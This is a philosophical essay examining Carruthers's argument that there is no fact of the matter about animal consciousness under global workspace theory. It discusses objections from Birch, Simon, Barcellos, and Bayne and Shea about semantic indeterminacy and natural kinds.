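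Birch concludes only that the workspace theory cannot settle the matter. He recommends looking for abilities that conscious perception makes easier in humans, then investigating whether animals have them and how those abilities are related. Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter, because he thinks the monkey has no separate property for Birch's evidence to reveal.

Carruthers does not take the mismatch as a reason to give up the theory. As Barcellos reports, he replies that it is a theory of human consciousness and that there is no mismatch in humans. In a passage Michel quotes, he adds that such a theory does not have to fit people's widely varying intuitions about animals. He also rejects dropping the consumer systems and counting nonconceptual content as conscious wherever it occurs, because humans have such content in unconscious perception too.

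### Conscious to a degree, or on one side of a line

Resemblance to the human workspace comes in degrees, but Carruthers rejects the view that consciousness does too, which would make a monkey more conscious than a bee and less conscious than a person. He rejects it partly because he can make no sense of a state that it is only somewhat like something to be in. Other philosophers dispute that, but his slides also contain two objections that do not depend on it. He allows there that the property our concept picks out may come in degrees, even if the concept itself is all-or-nothing. Ranking animals by that property would then require a measure of overall resemblance, and he denies that there is a single such measure to discover.

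Someone who says that consciousness is a matter of degree also has to say where it reaches zero, which is much the same problem as finding a boundary. An earthworm's nervous system has something in common with a human workspace, and so, more remotely, does a telephone exchange.

Another proposal keeps consciousness all-or-nothing and counts an animal's state as conscious if it is more like human global broadcasting than like human unconscious perception. The boundary would be vague, but many states would fall clearly on one side. In his slides, Carruthers compares this to defining red as any shade more similar to central red than to central yellow. That rule is sensible for shades between the two, where it counts a reddish orange as red but not a yellowish orange.

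The rule works because those shades lie between the two standards. Carruthers contrasts it with a definition of red as any shade more similar to central red than to central *blue*. On an ordinary colour wheel, yellow is closer to red than to blue, so this definition would classify yellow as red, which is wrong because yellow is not a kind of red.

Carruthers thinks that many animal states may resemble neither conscious nor unconscious human states. For example, when a jay goes back for food it hid days ago, its memory may be quite unlike a human memory that someone could describe and reflect on. It may be just as unlike the human cases he lists as unconscious, such as sleepwalking, acting from habit and perceiving something without attending to it. Even if the jay's memory were slightly more like one group than the other, that would hardly show that it belonged in that group.

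The unconscious cases also differ a lot from one another, so it is not obvious which to measure from. Like the proposal about degrees, this one needs a measure of overall similarity. Simon reports that Carruthers thinks drawing the line this way would leave more indeterminacy than before.

### How the weights decide the verdict

An invented example shows why the missing measure matters. Imagine that only the breadth of broadcasting and executive control count towards resemblance, and that researchers can score each from 0 to 1, with 1 for a typical adult human. Let *w* be the weight on breadth, so that executive control gets the remaining 1 − *w*. A creature's overall score is

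*w* × breadth + (1 − *w*) × executive control,

and it needs at least 0.6 to count as conscious. Three imaginary creatures then score as follows:

| Creature | Breadth | Executive control | Overall, *w* = 0.7 | Overall, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If breadth gets most of the weight, X counts as conscious and Y narrowly fails, but reversing the weights reverses the result, even though neither creature has changed. X passes whenever breadth gets at least half the weight, and Y passes whenever breadth gets at most two thirds, so both pass between those values. Researchers could know everything about X and Y and still have no reason to prefer one weighting to another. The example also makes an answer easier to reach, since it assumes that there are only two respects to weigh and that each has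 its own scale.

Z scores 0.9 whatever the weights, which fits Carruthers's concession that a few species might count as conscious on any reasonable weighting. But Z would fail if the threshold were 0.95, so the concession has to cover reasonable thresholds as well as reasonable weights. By the same reasoning, a creature that scored 0.1 on both would fail on every weighting, and Carruthers should presumably say that it is not conscious. His claim is most plausible for the many animals in between.

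The choice of weights makes a large difference for real animals. Black asks, on Carruthers's behalf, whether it matters more that contents reach the systems for higher-order thought or those for reasoning and decision making, or whether short-term memory is enough. Nieder's *In search for consciousness in animals* (2022) proposes working memory and voluntary attention as behavioural signs of awareness, by which many animals might qualify. Someone who gave most of the weight to thought about one's own mind would count very few animals as conscious.

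Carruthers calls any such choice of weighting a stipulation. He would be wrong if some fact made one weighting correct. It could be a fact about nature, such as a broadcasting mechanism that many species share, or a fact about what people mean when they think of their experience. He uses the negative semantic argument to show that what people mean does not make any one weighting correct.

### The negative semantic argument

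The argument can take this form:

1. To ask whether a nonhuman state is conscious is to ask whether one's first-person concept of experience, "this", applies to it.
2. There are no qualia, so "this" does not pick out an intrinsic feel that the state simply has or lacks.
3. What "this" applies to depends on how people use it, that is, on what they intend by it or how they are disposed to classify states with it.
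4. People use it to think about their own broadcast states, and nothing in that use settles how closely a nonhuman state must resemble these, or in which respects.
5. So nothing settles whether "this" applies to a state that resembles them only in part, and there is no fact of the matter about whether the state is conscious.

The controversial step is 3, because what many words refer to depends on more than how the speaker uses them. A novice who calls the wrong mushroom a chanterelle is mistaken, since she defers to people who know mushrooms better than she does. "Water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew about hydrogen, since people used the word for whatever kind of stuff was in the rivers and wells. Carruthers denies in *Reducing the Phenomenal* that phenomenal concepts work in either way. In his view, a person who thinks "this" about a pain isn't bound by public rules, doesn't defer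 to experts, and isn't trying to pick out whatever underlying property explains the pain. Simon objects that a concept may refer to a natural kind even if its users don't intend it to, in which case it could have a boundary that its users didn't set.

One might also object to step 4 because people do not apply the concept only to themselves. Most people would readily say that a dog with a broken leg feels something like the pain they would feel. If use fixes reference, this readiness seems to be part of the use. Carruthers dismisses a similar appeal to what "we tend to" think about people with brain damage. He says that without a successful theory of what phenomenal concepts pick out, intuitions about which other creatures they cover have no warrant. He points out that some people restrict consciousness to humans, while others extend it to all mammals, invertebrates, and even plants or subatomic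 particles.

Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust intuitions about plants and particles, but a weaker reason to distrust intuitions about dogs. Carruthers needs to explain why a person's readiness to classify her own pains helps to fix her concept, while her readiness to classify a dog's pains is only an opinion. He can say that the concept is first-personal, meaning that she applies it to her own pain by having the pain and attending to it. She can't do this with the dog's pain, so she can only guess that it is similar.

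The way people use the concept does not support a definite "no" either. Carruthers writes that the states people pick out with phenomenal concepts cannot be separated from their causal roles, which include availability for report, reflection and higher-order thought. If those roles were part of what people meant, an animal that lacked them would definitely not be conscious. But phenomenal concepts are conceptually isolated, so when someone thinks "this" about a toothache, their meaning includes nothing about which systems can use that state.

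### Intentions, dispositions and Birch's dilemma

Carruthers describes the relevant use in different ways. According to Barcellos, he says in some places that intentions fix what a phenomenal concept refers to, and in others, sometimes in the same book, that dispositions to judge do.

Birch argues that the appeal to intentions leads to a dilemma, which Barcellos reconstructs. If intentions fix what a concept refers to, a person who attends to a pain and thinks "this" intends to refer to how it feels, not to information broadcast around her brain. Her concept then seems to refer to a qualitative feel, which Birch takes to conflict with qualia irrealism. If intentions do not fix the reference, her concept might refer to qualia, a natural kind or something else she isn't thinking of. The fact that her intentions leave open whether the concept applies to monkeys would then prove little, because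 something else might settle it.

Carruthers has a fair answer to the claim that intentions lead to qualia, which is that people can intend to refer to a thing without knowing what it is. A visitor who points across a room and says "that man" may refer to the mayor without knowing he is the mayor. She could likewise refer to broadcast content by attending to a feel, and the phenomenal concept strategy predicts that she would not recognise it as broadcast content. Barcellos himself says that the dilemma does not assume that the feels people have in mind are qualia. Without that assumption, it is hard to see how their intentions could show that qualia exist.

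However, this answer makes the other half of the dilemma more pressing. The visitor refers to the mayor because he is the man standing there, whatever she believes about him. If "this" works in the same way, its reference depends partly on what is present when she uses it. The nature of that thing might then set a boundary for her concept that her intentions do not, and Carruthers needs a separate argument to rule out that possibility.

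Barcellos develops the objection by noting that people's intentions might vary widely. He imagines people enjoying an ice cream on the beach and thinking "this is a pleasurable experience". A panpsychist, who believes that all matter has some experiential property, may say she means that kind of property. A dualist may say he means something nonphysical, and a third person may say she means her whole body's interaction with the world. Carruthers could set such theorists aside and consider only ordinary people, but Barcellos thinks this would be ad hoc, and he doubts that ordinary people agree either.

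Barcellos cites research by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, which he takes to show that people use the word "consciousness" for pleasant or unpleasant states, and a study by Rodrigo Díaz suggesting that the intuitions behind the hard problem are not very widespread. He thinks that a philosopher who takes science as seriously as Carruthers does should rely on such evidence, gathered in many cultures, rather than on his own sense of what people mean.

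A defender of Carruthers can reply that a thinker's dispositions determine what "this" covers, namely whatever nonconceptual contents would prompt the same judgement in that thinker. The panpsychist and the dualist have different theories of pleasure, but they would probably call the same mouthfuls of ice cream pleasurable, so their theories need not affect what their concepts cover. Barcellos answers that dispositions may also vary because of culture or inborn differences, and that nobody could check, since only the person who has an experience has access to it.

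Even if he is right, this would not give anyone a definite answer about monkeys. It could add to the indeterminacy, because two people with different dispositions might have concepts that cover different states, so a monkey could be conscious by one person's concept and not by the other's.

Barcellos suggests, more damagingly, that the indeterminacy may come from Carruthers's theory of reference and have nothing to do with animals. He finds little argument for that theory in Carruthers's work, and on a different theory the concept of phenomenal consciousness might have a boundary. But Birch (2022) gives a reason to think some indeterminacy would remain. He considers materialists who, like Carruthers, think that consciousness is physical but that nobody could work this out from the concepts alone. If they are right, Birch finds it hard to avoid concluding that the concept is radically indeterminate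 between a neuronal property distinctive of mammals and a functional property that many more animals share. There might then be no fact about whether a crow is conscious. A monkey presumably has both properties and would be conscious either way, so Birch's argument allows a definite answer for many more animals than Carruthers's does.

The appeal to dispositions also leaves Carruthers to explain how a person could apply her concept to a monkey. She exercises her dispositions only on her own mental states, never on the monkey's, so she would have to ask how those dispositions would operate in the monkey's mind. Carruthers takes up that question in his positive semantic argument.

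## What would make it true that a monkey has a state like this one?

Someone who knew everything about a monkey's brain and behaviour could still look at a ripe tomato, attend to her own experience, and wonder whether the monkey ever has a state like *this*. Carruthers agrees in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that she can ask this question. In his positive semantic argument, he tries to work out what would make the answer "yes" and concludes that nobody can evaluate that condition for a monkey.

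In his book, Carruthers uses a notation to keep the question in the first person. Notes from a discussion group on the book, *Consciousness And Moral Status Reading Group* (2020), quote him as writing "this-R" for a person's concept of an experience of red and "this-E" for her concept of her experience as a whole. Asking whether a monkey is conscious then means asking whether any of its perceptual states are this-E.

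Carruthers denies that qualia exist. If they did, a state "of this sort" would be one with the same intrinsic feel. Without them, he has to explain the phrase another way.

### A neighbourhood of this sort

Carruthers uses a comparison in *The Positive Semantic Argument*. A woman who is moving to a new city visits part of it and says that this is the sort of neighbourhood where her family should live. She may have no single feature in mind. Perhaps the old trees and the noise from a school playground both influenced her, but she couldn't say how much. She isn't following a public rule about what counts as "this sort" or deferring to an estate agent.

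She can still ask whether another part of the city is of this sort too. Her first judgement came from dispositions that would lead her to count some places as of this sort and not others. Carruthers suggests that the other neighbourhood is of this sort if someone with exactly the same dispositions would judge it so on seeing it. Her thought can therefore be true or false of places she has never visited, although she can't define the sort she means.

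Crelier and Marte (2021), in *Mentes humanas y mentes animales*, a review of Carruthers's book, object to this way of giving a concept its meaning. Drawing on Wittgenstein's private language argument, they say that a person must be able to apply a concept wrongly as well as rightly. If her dispositions alone determine what falls under a concept, there is no independent standard for judging them, and Crelier and Marte think the concept then loses its meaning.

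Carruthers can allow for some mistakes. The woman might misjudge a street because she is tired, and so depart from the judgement her dispositions would normally produce. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the dispositions themselves still can't be wrong. Her judgements about neighbourhoods have an outside check, since she may move in and be miserable. Nothing similar could show her that she had been grouping her experiences wrongly all along.

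Crelier and Marte suggest that phenomenal concepts are more public than Carruthers thinks. People direct one another's attention to aspects of an experience, and they describe shades and sounds instead of just thinking "this red". An animal might therefore show that it has such concepts by attending to very fine differences, which researchers can test. This last step is doubtful, because a bird could be sensitive to the difference between two greens without any thought about its seeing. Crelier and Marte also accept that unconscious systems might be using the fine-grained content, so researchers would need a theory of consciousness to tell which systems matter. That leaves them with the question of how much of the human workspace is enough.

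### From another adult to a monkey

When Carruthers applies the comparison to minds, he makes a change that turns out to be important. The woman's dispositions stay in her, or in someone like her, who then visits the other neighbourhood. To find out whether another creature has states like this, Carruthers places the dispositions in the creature itself. His condition, which Barcellos quotes from the book, comes to this:

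> Creature C has perceptual states that are this-E if and only if, were the dispositions behind my use of "this-E" present in C, they would lead to the judgement that some of C's perceptual states are this-E.

The condition is true of another adult human. Barcellos imagines a woman and a man in front of a blue painting by Rothko. The woman enjoys the colour and thinks "this" about her experience. To apply the condition to the man, she supposes that he has her dispositions to judge. He already has very similar ones, since he can reflect on his own perceptions and, if he thinks about it, can wonder whether a creature just like him might lack *this*. The supposition therefore changes almost nothing about his mind, so the result applies to him.

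A believer in qualia would object that his judgement shows nothing about how blue feels to him, but this objection assumes an intrinsic feel, which Carruthers has already rejected. Even if people's dispositions vary, as Barcellos suspects, giving one adult's dispositions to another would be a much smaller change than giving them to a monkey.

To judge that some of one's perceptual states are this-E is to think about one's own mind. A monkey with the dispositions to make this judgement would need to be capable of explicit, reflective thought about its own nonconceptual states. Carruthers assumes that real monkeys are not capable of this. In a passage that Barcellos quotes, he says that when he supposes a monkey has the dispositions, "I am no longer thinking about a monkey's mind". He is then thinking about some other creature with human-like abilities, not the monkey the question was about.

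### Why the answer is not simply "no"

A monkey lacks the dispositions, so it never judges that it has a state like this. Carruthers does not conclude from this that monkeys are not conscious, because the condition concerns what a monkey *would* judge if it had the dispositions. Such a conditional can be true even though its first half is false. For example, it may be true that this monkey would have eaten a grape if someone had offered it one, although nobody did. The condition would give the answer "no" only if the altered monkey reflected on its perceptions and found none that were like this, and there is no reason to expect that.

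The sentence about the grape is easy to assess because the monkey in it has the real monkey's appetite. The condition about experience requires, in Carruthers's words, "a world in which monkey minds are much more similar to human ones", so he says it cannot be evaluated for the monkey as it actually is. Barcellos takes this to mean that the claim that monkeys have states like this is neither true nor false.

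It is less clear why a great change in the monkey would mean that the condition can't be evaluated. Carruthers has just described the altered monkey, and it seems easy enough to say what it would judge.

### The goldfish that passes too easily

Simon applies Carruthers's condition to a goldfish. Philosophers usually evaluate a claim about what would have happened by considering the possible situations, or "worlds", where its "if" clause is true and as little else as possible differs from the actual world. The goldfish's nearest counterpart with the right dispositions has a global workspace and human abilities for thinking about its own mind. This counterpart will correctly judge that some of its states are this-E. Carruthers's condition therefore implies that the actual goldfish is conscious, whatever its own mind is like.

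Simon says this argument is too easy. The same reasoning would show that a bee is conscious, or any other creature that has perceptual states and that we can suppose has a human workspace. The animal meets the condition only because we have supposed that it has the required kind of mind.

The same problem arises in other attempts to define a property by what would happen in a test. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device, the "electro-fink", which makes the wire live whenever something is about to touch it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, but until then the wire is dead. The test fails because carrying it out changes the property it is meant to detect.

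The comparison is awkward for Carruthers because there is a fact about whether the wire is live. The test's failure shows only that we shouldn't define "live" by what would happen if someone touched the wire. A critic can likewise argue that if we can't sensibly apply the condition for consciousness to a goldfish, it may be the wrong condition. Carruthers can answer that an electrician can define "live" by voltage instead, whereas once we give up qualia, only our dispositions determine what "this" applies to. His argument then depends on that claim about phenomenal concepts.

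Simon finds a further difficulty with individual states. Suppose the goldfish registers a faint movement at the edge of its tank. One way of giving the fish a human kind of mind would bring this state into the workspace, where the fish could judge it to be this-E. Another would leave the state outside the workspace, where it would be unconscious, as many human perceptions are. Since the two altered fish are equally close to the real one, Simon concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether the goldfish's state is conscious.

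That conclusion also depends on how one treats ties between equally near worlds. Quine's example was the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. In some of the nearest worlds where the two are compatriots, both are Italian, and in others both are French. On David Lewis's theory, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, because he is not Italian in all of those worlds. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, the claim is neither true nor false. Simon's conclusion fits Stalnaker's treatment. On Lewis's, it would be false that the fish would judge the state to be this-E, so Carruthers's condition would make the state definitely *not* conscious.

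The possible results for the goldfish are these:

| Treatment of the supposition | Is the goldfish conscious? | Is the disputed state conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest worlds, with Lewis's rule for ties | yes | no |
| Nearest worlds, with Stalnaker's rule for ties | yes | no fact of the matter |
| The supposition is illegitimate | no fact of the matter | no fact of the matter |

Both versions of the nearest-world reading make the goldfish conscious, so neither gives Carruthers the result he wants. Under Lewis's rule, the goldfish could even be conscious without having any conscious states, if each of its states were conscious in some of the nearest worlds but not in others.

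Simon finds it unclear whether Carruthers accepts the results of the nearest-world reading or thinks that ascribing consciousness to animals makes no sense. Carruthers's wording favours the view that the supposition is illegitimate. In the discussion of *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he says that the condition cannot be evaluated *because* projecting his dispositions into a very different mind presupposes that it has the structure of a human mind. The reading group's notes quote a similar passage from the book, where he calls it "illegitimate" to project his concepts into minds significantly different from his own, since this presupposes that they are "other than they really are".

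On this reading, answering either "yes" or "no" to the question about the monkey assumes something false, just as it would if someone asked whether a barge's captain had retired when the barge never had a captain. This reading leads to "no fact of the matter" more naturally than the comparison of possible worlds does, and it explains why Carruthers does not accept the altered monkey's "yes" as the final answer.

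However, Carruthers still has to say how different a mind must be before the projection becomes illegitimate. He mentions two features, that the mind is very different from his own and that it can't form "this" thoughts about its perceptual states. Only the second gives a fairly clear boundary. If some apes turned out to have such thoughts, he would have to apply the condition to them, and it might be true.

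A reader of the post asked why the argument doesn't also imply that there is no fact about whether plants, lakes or mountains are conscious. Carruthers did not reply, but his condition suggests an answer. It concerns a creature's perceptual states, and a lake has none, so he can say that lakes are definitely not conscious. Plants would be harder for him if their responses to light counted as a simple kind of perception.

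### Lacking the concept and lacking the state

Another reader, Alan, asked whether the monkey example shows only that the monkey lacks a *concept* of consciousness, not that it lacks consciousness. The worry is reasonable, because creatures have many properties that they can't judge themselves to have. A monkey can have diabetes without having the concept of diabetes, and we can understand the diagnosis without imagining a monkey that knows medicine.

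Carruthers avoids the simplest form of this mistake because his condition requires only that the creature would judge its state to be this-E if it had the dispositions. If the creature had to actually make the judgement for its state to be conscious, monkeys would definitely not be conscious, and neither would human experiences that nobody happened to think about be conscious. Carruthers doesn't accept either conclusion.

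Carruthers told Alan that the concept of consciousness is first-personal. Consciousness is what he thinks about when he has a thought such as "When I die, all *this* will be gone." To ask whether another being has states like this is to ask what judgement his dispositions would produce in that being. In a fairly mature human, they would produce the judgement that the person has such states, but for a mind that cannot form such thoughts, what they would produce cannot be evaluated.

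This explains how he arrives at his answer, but it doesn't show that Alan is wrong. Alan could accept that a person first picks out consciousness by thinking "this" and still hold that a monkey might also have the state she picks out. Doctors once identified diabetes by the sweetness of a patient's urine, but creatures that can't taste that sweetness or name the disease can still have it. To rule out treating consciousness the same way, Carruthers has to rely on his claim that phenomenal concepts don't track an underlying nature the way names of diseases do.

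A reader named Oliver put the opposing view more generally. He said that his acquaintance with many colours had given him a general concept of experiencing colour, and he couldn't see how there could be no fact about whether a given animal can experience colour. Carruthers agrees that there is a fact about whether an animal can discriminate colours. But if Oliver means having experiences of the same kind as his own, something has to determine which experiences belong to that kind, and making the concept more general doesn't do that.

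### Judging the monkey from outside

The difficulty about concepts arises because Carruthers makes the monkey judge its own state. People judge what a neighbourhood is like or whether a joke is funny, and neither has to judge itself. So one might keep the dispositions in the human being and ask what she would judge about the monkey. According to Simon, Carruthers begins with a version of this test. He supposes that asking about a creature means asking something like whether he would judge its perceptual states to be this-E if he were aware of them. He then refines this into the condition that places his dispositions in the creature.

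Simon's account doesn't explain the change, but Carruthers has good reasons to make it. A person may become aware of a monkey's state by studying a recording of its brain. She then thinks of the state in scientific terms. Her phenomenal concept is isolated from those terms, so she can't tell from the recording whether to apply it.

She might instead become aware of the state by having it herself. If the pattern of activity in the monkey's visual system were copied into hers and entered her workspace, she would probably judge that it was like this. But the copy would be available to all her human consumer systems, so she would be judging a state of her own mind. The test would also give the wrong result for human perception. If a person's perception of a masked word were copied into her workspace, she would judge it to be like this too, although the original was unconscious.

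A more careful version would leave the monkey's mind alone and use a cable to send the human observer whatever the monkey's workspace broadcast. The observer would in effect become one more consumer system, and the monkey's attention would still determine which contents she received. This is closer to visiting another neighbourhood, because what she is judging stays much the same.

But a surgeon has to choose where to attach the cable. If it carried signals from the systems that guide the monkey's hand, the observer might have experiences corresponding to states that are unconscious in humans. The surgeon would choose the workspace only if she already thought that contents broadcast there, to the monkey's more limited set of systems, were the right candidates for consciousness. Even then, the observer would be applying "this" to what arrived in her own mind.

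One could also set aside the imaginary surgery, ask which features of a person's state prompt her judgement, and look for them in the monkey. But a content prompts a judgement partly because of what it represents and partly because it reaches a system that can make the judgement. If reaching such a system is required, the monkey's state definitely doesn't qualify. If only what the state represents counts, unconscious human perceptions qualify too. The monkey's state would qualify under an intermediate requirement, such as reaching some systems for memory and planning, but the person's use of "this" doesn't select that requirement over the others.

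The outside tests don't provide the definite answer that Carruthers's condition fails to give, but they do weaken his reason for saying that there is none. He presents the problem as one of projecting human dispositions into a creature that can't have them. The last proposal involves no such projection and still gives no definite answer, because the use of "this" doesn't settle which features matter. The negative semantic argument relies on that gap, so the positive argument adds less than it first seems to, unless Carruthers can show that his condition is the only way to understand the question.

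### An argument that allows for degrees

The positive argument has one advantage over the negative argument, which Barcellos points out. It does not rely on the claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Suppose consciousness came in degrees, and someone asked whether the monkey's state was *somewhat* like this. On Carruthers's account, the answer would depend on whether the monkey, if it had the human dispositions, would judge its state to be somewhat like this. He would have the same reason to call that question unevaluable.

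Some objections to Carruthers's view therefore don't defeat this argument. Birch accuses him of a double standard about the ordinary concept of consciousness. People find it intuitive that consciousness has no degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Birch objects that Carruthers treats the first intuition as beyond challenge but expects science to overturn the second. Carruthers's positive argument doesn't depend on the first intuition. He still has to justify giving up the second, and for that he relies on his account of what phenomenal concepts refer to.

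The positive argument is therefore still open to Simon's objection that a phenomenal concept may refer to a natural kind regardless of what its users intend. If it does, we don't need to ask what anyone would judge after an imaginary change to the monkey's mind. The monkey would be conscious if its states belonged to the right kind, even if it couldn't think about its experience.

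## Could a broadcasting mechanism shared across species settle the question?

"Water" could refer to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry because water is a natural kind, meaning that all samples of it share an underlying nature that explains why they behave alike. If consciousness is a natural kind too, a monkey could be conscious because its brain contains the same thing as ours, and nobody would have to decide how much weight to give each resemblance between its mind and a human one. Simon finds this the most plausible of the proposals Carruthers considers for settling the matter.

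Natural kinds are looser in biology than in chemistry. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea count a collection of natural properties as a kind if the properties occur together more often than they would by chance, and if there is a single reason why they do. Blackbirds are a kind in this sense because they inherit their shared features from common ancestors, even if no one feature makes a bird a blackbird. So consciousness could be a kind without having a defining property like a chemical formula.

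### Two candidates

Carruthers considers two kinds that are close to the global workspace. The broader one is a functional role that he calls, in a phrase Simon quotes, "a (virtual) 'center' for the mind". A creature has such a centre if many of its subsystems coordinate their activity around a single set of representations. It doesn't need speech or thoughts about its own mind. For example, a jay that wants to dig up hidden food may see a rival watching. The jay has a centre if its hunger, its memory of the hiding place and its sight of the rival all contribute to one set of representations that guides what it does next.

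The narrower candidate is biological and consists of the attention-like networks that play this coordinating role in actual brains. It differs from the broader one much as "feathered forelimb" differs from "wing", a term that also covers the featherless wings of bats.

According to Simon, either candidate would make many animals definitely conscious, although both have somewhat vague boundaries. He doesn't list the animals, but monkeys would probably qualify under both. Insects are harder to place. Birch discusses Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's argument that a region of the insect brain, the central complex, combines information from several senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings and sends the results to the motor systems. Barron and Klein were applying Merker's theory, not the workspace theory, but the central complex as they describe it could well be a functional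 centre. It is much less likely to be the same biological kind of network that humans have, so a honeybee might be conscious if consciousness is the functional kind but not if it is the biological kind.

### Why Carruthers rejects both

Carruthers's first reason is that neither candidate explains why people find consciousness so puzzling. Black reports that Carruthers thinks only access to the systems for reflective thought and higher-order awareness explains this puzzlement. A jay could have an excellent centre and never wonder whether a creature just like it might lack the experience it is having.

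But what makes people think about a thing may not be part of the thing. Householders notice a gas leak because the supplier adds a compound with a strong smell, but that compound is not part of the methane. Access to reflection might likewise explain how people come to think about consciousness, while what they are thinking about is a state of the centre, which jays have too.

Carruthers could answer that chemists can identify methane without smelling it, whereas people first identify consciousness through these thoughts. But if access to the systems for reflection is part of what consciousness is, a jay that lacks those systems is definitely not conscious, which Carruthers doesn't accept. If it isn't, the first reason doesn't rule out the centre. To avoid both results, he has to say that nothing settles whether consciousness requires this access, and he relies on his account of phenomenal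 concepts to support that claim.

His second reason comes from that account. In a 2018 paper that Bayne and Shea quote, Carruthers writes that everyone since Saul Kripke has agreed that people don't use terms for conscious states as natural-kind terms. Kripke pointed out that a liquid could look and taste just like water without being water, but that anything that feels just like pain is pain. Carruthers concludes that when we think about our experiences, "we mean to refer just to those felt qualities themselves".

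Bayne and Shea think this contrast is false. Someone who believes that consciousness is a natural kind can intend to refer to both the felt quality and the kind, since she takes them to be the same thing. Bayne and Shea also doubt that the intention matters. If the felt quality of pain is a natural kind, a person who means only the felt quality still refers to a natural kind. Anyone who insists that the felt quality is not a kind assumes what Carruthers needs to show.

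Carruthers is badly placed to insist on it, because he already holds that the felt quality is broadcast content, though people don't recognise it as such. He can say that this content has many properties at once. When a woman attends to her headache, the content of her experience belongs to a functional centre, occupies a network for attention and is available for speech. Attending to the headache doesn't single out any one of these as the property she means. If her concept picks out just one, something other than her intentions must make it do so.

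### Reference magnetism

Simon suggests that the naturalness of the candidates may do so. According to reference magnetism, a view he takes from the philosopher Theodore Sider, when several things fit the way people use a word, the word tends to refer to the most natural of them.

The main reason to believe something like this is that use seems to leave reference open even for very ordinary words. Kripke's best-known example concerns addition, and one can adapt it as follows. Let *N* be a number so large that nobody could ever calculate with it, and define a rival operation:

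*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are smaller than *N*, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum that anyone has done or could do fits ⊕ as well as it fits addition. So if use alone fixed reference, there would be no fact about whether people mean addition or ⊕ by "plus". Yet they surely mean addition. A believer in reference magnetism explains this by saying that addition is more natural than ⊕, which has an arbitrary break in it.

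The same could be true of the concept "this". Whenever a person applies it to her own experience, she has the full set of human consumer systems, a functional centre and attention-like networks, so her use of the concept fits all three. The full human set looks like a mixture of things that happen to go together in one species. If the attention-like networks form a more natural kind, her concept may refer to them without her intending it to, and a monkey with those networks would then be conscious.

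Researchers might not know which candidate is the most natural. Simon says that it could be these networks or, for all anyone knows, the kind of memory loop that Block's theory describes. But there would still be a fact about monkeys, which researchers had not yet found. This is a serious objection to the negative semantic argument, since Simon can accept everything Carruthers says about how people use phenomenal concepts and still hold that something settles what those concepts refer to.

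The objection works only if one candidate is clearly more natural than the others, but words sometimes turn out to cover several kinds. Doctors used to diagnose hepatitis by its symptoms, and researchers later found that different viruses cause it. It would be strange to say that the word had always meant the disease caused by just one of them. If two workspace-like kinds were equally natural and bees belonged to only one, there might be no fact about whether bees are conscious. A monkey that belonged to both would still be conscious. To leave the monkey's case open too, Carruthers would need a third, equally natural candidate that excluded monkeys. The most likely one is a workspace that feeds into thought about one's own mind.

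### Birch's core mechanism

Simon's proposal works only if a suitable kind exists. Birch argues that Carruthers is too quick to dismiss the "live empirical possibility" that consciousness is linked to a core broadcasting mechanism that a wide range of animals share. If Birch is right, a monkey could have the whole core mechanism, attached to fewer systems than in humans, rather than a partial version of the human workspace.

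In a preprint of the same paper, Birch wrote that animals might share the mechanism "(determinately)", a word missing from the published abstract. The word matters because if animals had the mechanism only to some degree, Carruthers could ask how much of it was enough for consciousness.

Baars and Dehaene seem to assume that such a core exists. According to Black, Dehaene relies heavily on animal studies and says that humans share the workspace with many other animals, and Baars has co-written many articles on animal consciousness. Black thinks the charitable reading is that both define the workspace by functions and consumer systems that many species have, even though they often discuss its uses in humans.

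Birch distinguishes a cautious reading of the theory from an ambitious one. On the cautious reading, the theory covers only healthy adult humans, who can report their experiences. On the ambitious reading, a global broadcasting mechanism is evidence of consciousness in any creature that has one. Baars and Dehaene are willing to extend the theory to other creatures, which requires something like the ambitious reading. Their willingness makes it harder for Carruthers to present his conclusion as a consequence of the theory they developed, though it is not evidence that they are right. His conclusion follows only from his own version, in which the human consumer systems help to define the workspace.

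There are biological reasons to expect a shared mechanism. Black argues that human brains are so similar to those of other mammals that a uniquely human consciousness would be as surprising as a fundamentally different human immune system. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, look for the workspace's origins much further back in vertebrate evolution and relate its architecture to perception, attention, memory and evaluation. If vertebrates inherited the core of the workspace from a common ancestor, fish, birds and mammals might share it. Bees and octopuses could have only a counterpart that evolved separately, which would count if consciousness is a functional kind but perhaps not if it is a biological one.

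Carruthers can accept most of this, since he agrees that many animals have something like a workspace. He only has to deny that sharing part of the human workspace settles whether they are conscious.

### How researchers could look for it

Bayne and Shea describe how researchers might find out whether consciousness is a natural kind, using hepatitis as their model. Doctors first noticed that some cases spread in outbreaks, while others had a longer incubation period and no obvious source. They looked for the causes of these patterns and found the viruses. A test for a virus can now correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

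For consciousness, researchers would begin with abilities that seem to go with it in adults, such as reporting what one sees, acting deliberately and remembering events. They would then add less obvious ones, such as learning that one stimulus predicts another, which seems to require awareness of both stimuli or at least to be much easier with it. If these abilities tend to come and go together as people's conscious states change, they probably have a common cause.

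How far consciousness extends would depend on what that cause is. If the abilities go together because of a certain way of processing information, a bird or an octopus might process information in the same way with a very different brain. If the cause is a pattern of resonance between the thalamus and the cortex, a test for it would be useless in an octopus, which has neither.

Bayne and Shea recognise that research on humans could mistake a human peculiarity for something essential, and they use nitrogen to explain how to avoid this. People had always found nitrogen to be a gas under ordinary conditions, but once chemists understood what it is, they could see that it is a gas only at certain temperatures and pressures. Similarly, researchers who understood how broadcasting leads to verbal report could see whether the same mechanism might exist in an animal without speech.

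Ian Phillips objects that people disagree too much about the signs of consciousness for this method to get started, since different initial choices could lead to different clusters. Bayne and Shea reply that researchers' lists of signs overlap a great deal and that, if there is a natural kind, groups with different starting points should converge on it as they add more signs. They admit that the groups might arrive at different kinds, as researchers studying hepatitis A and hepatitis B could have done.

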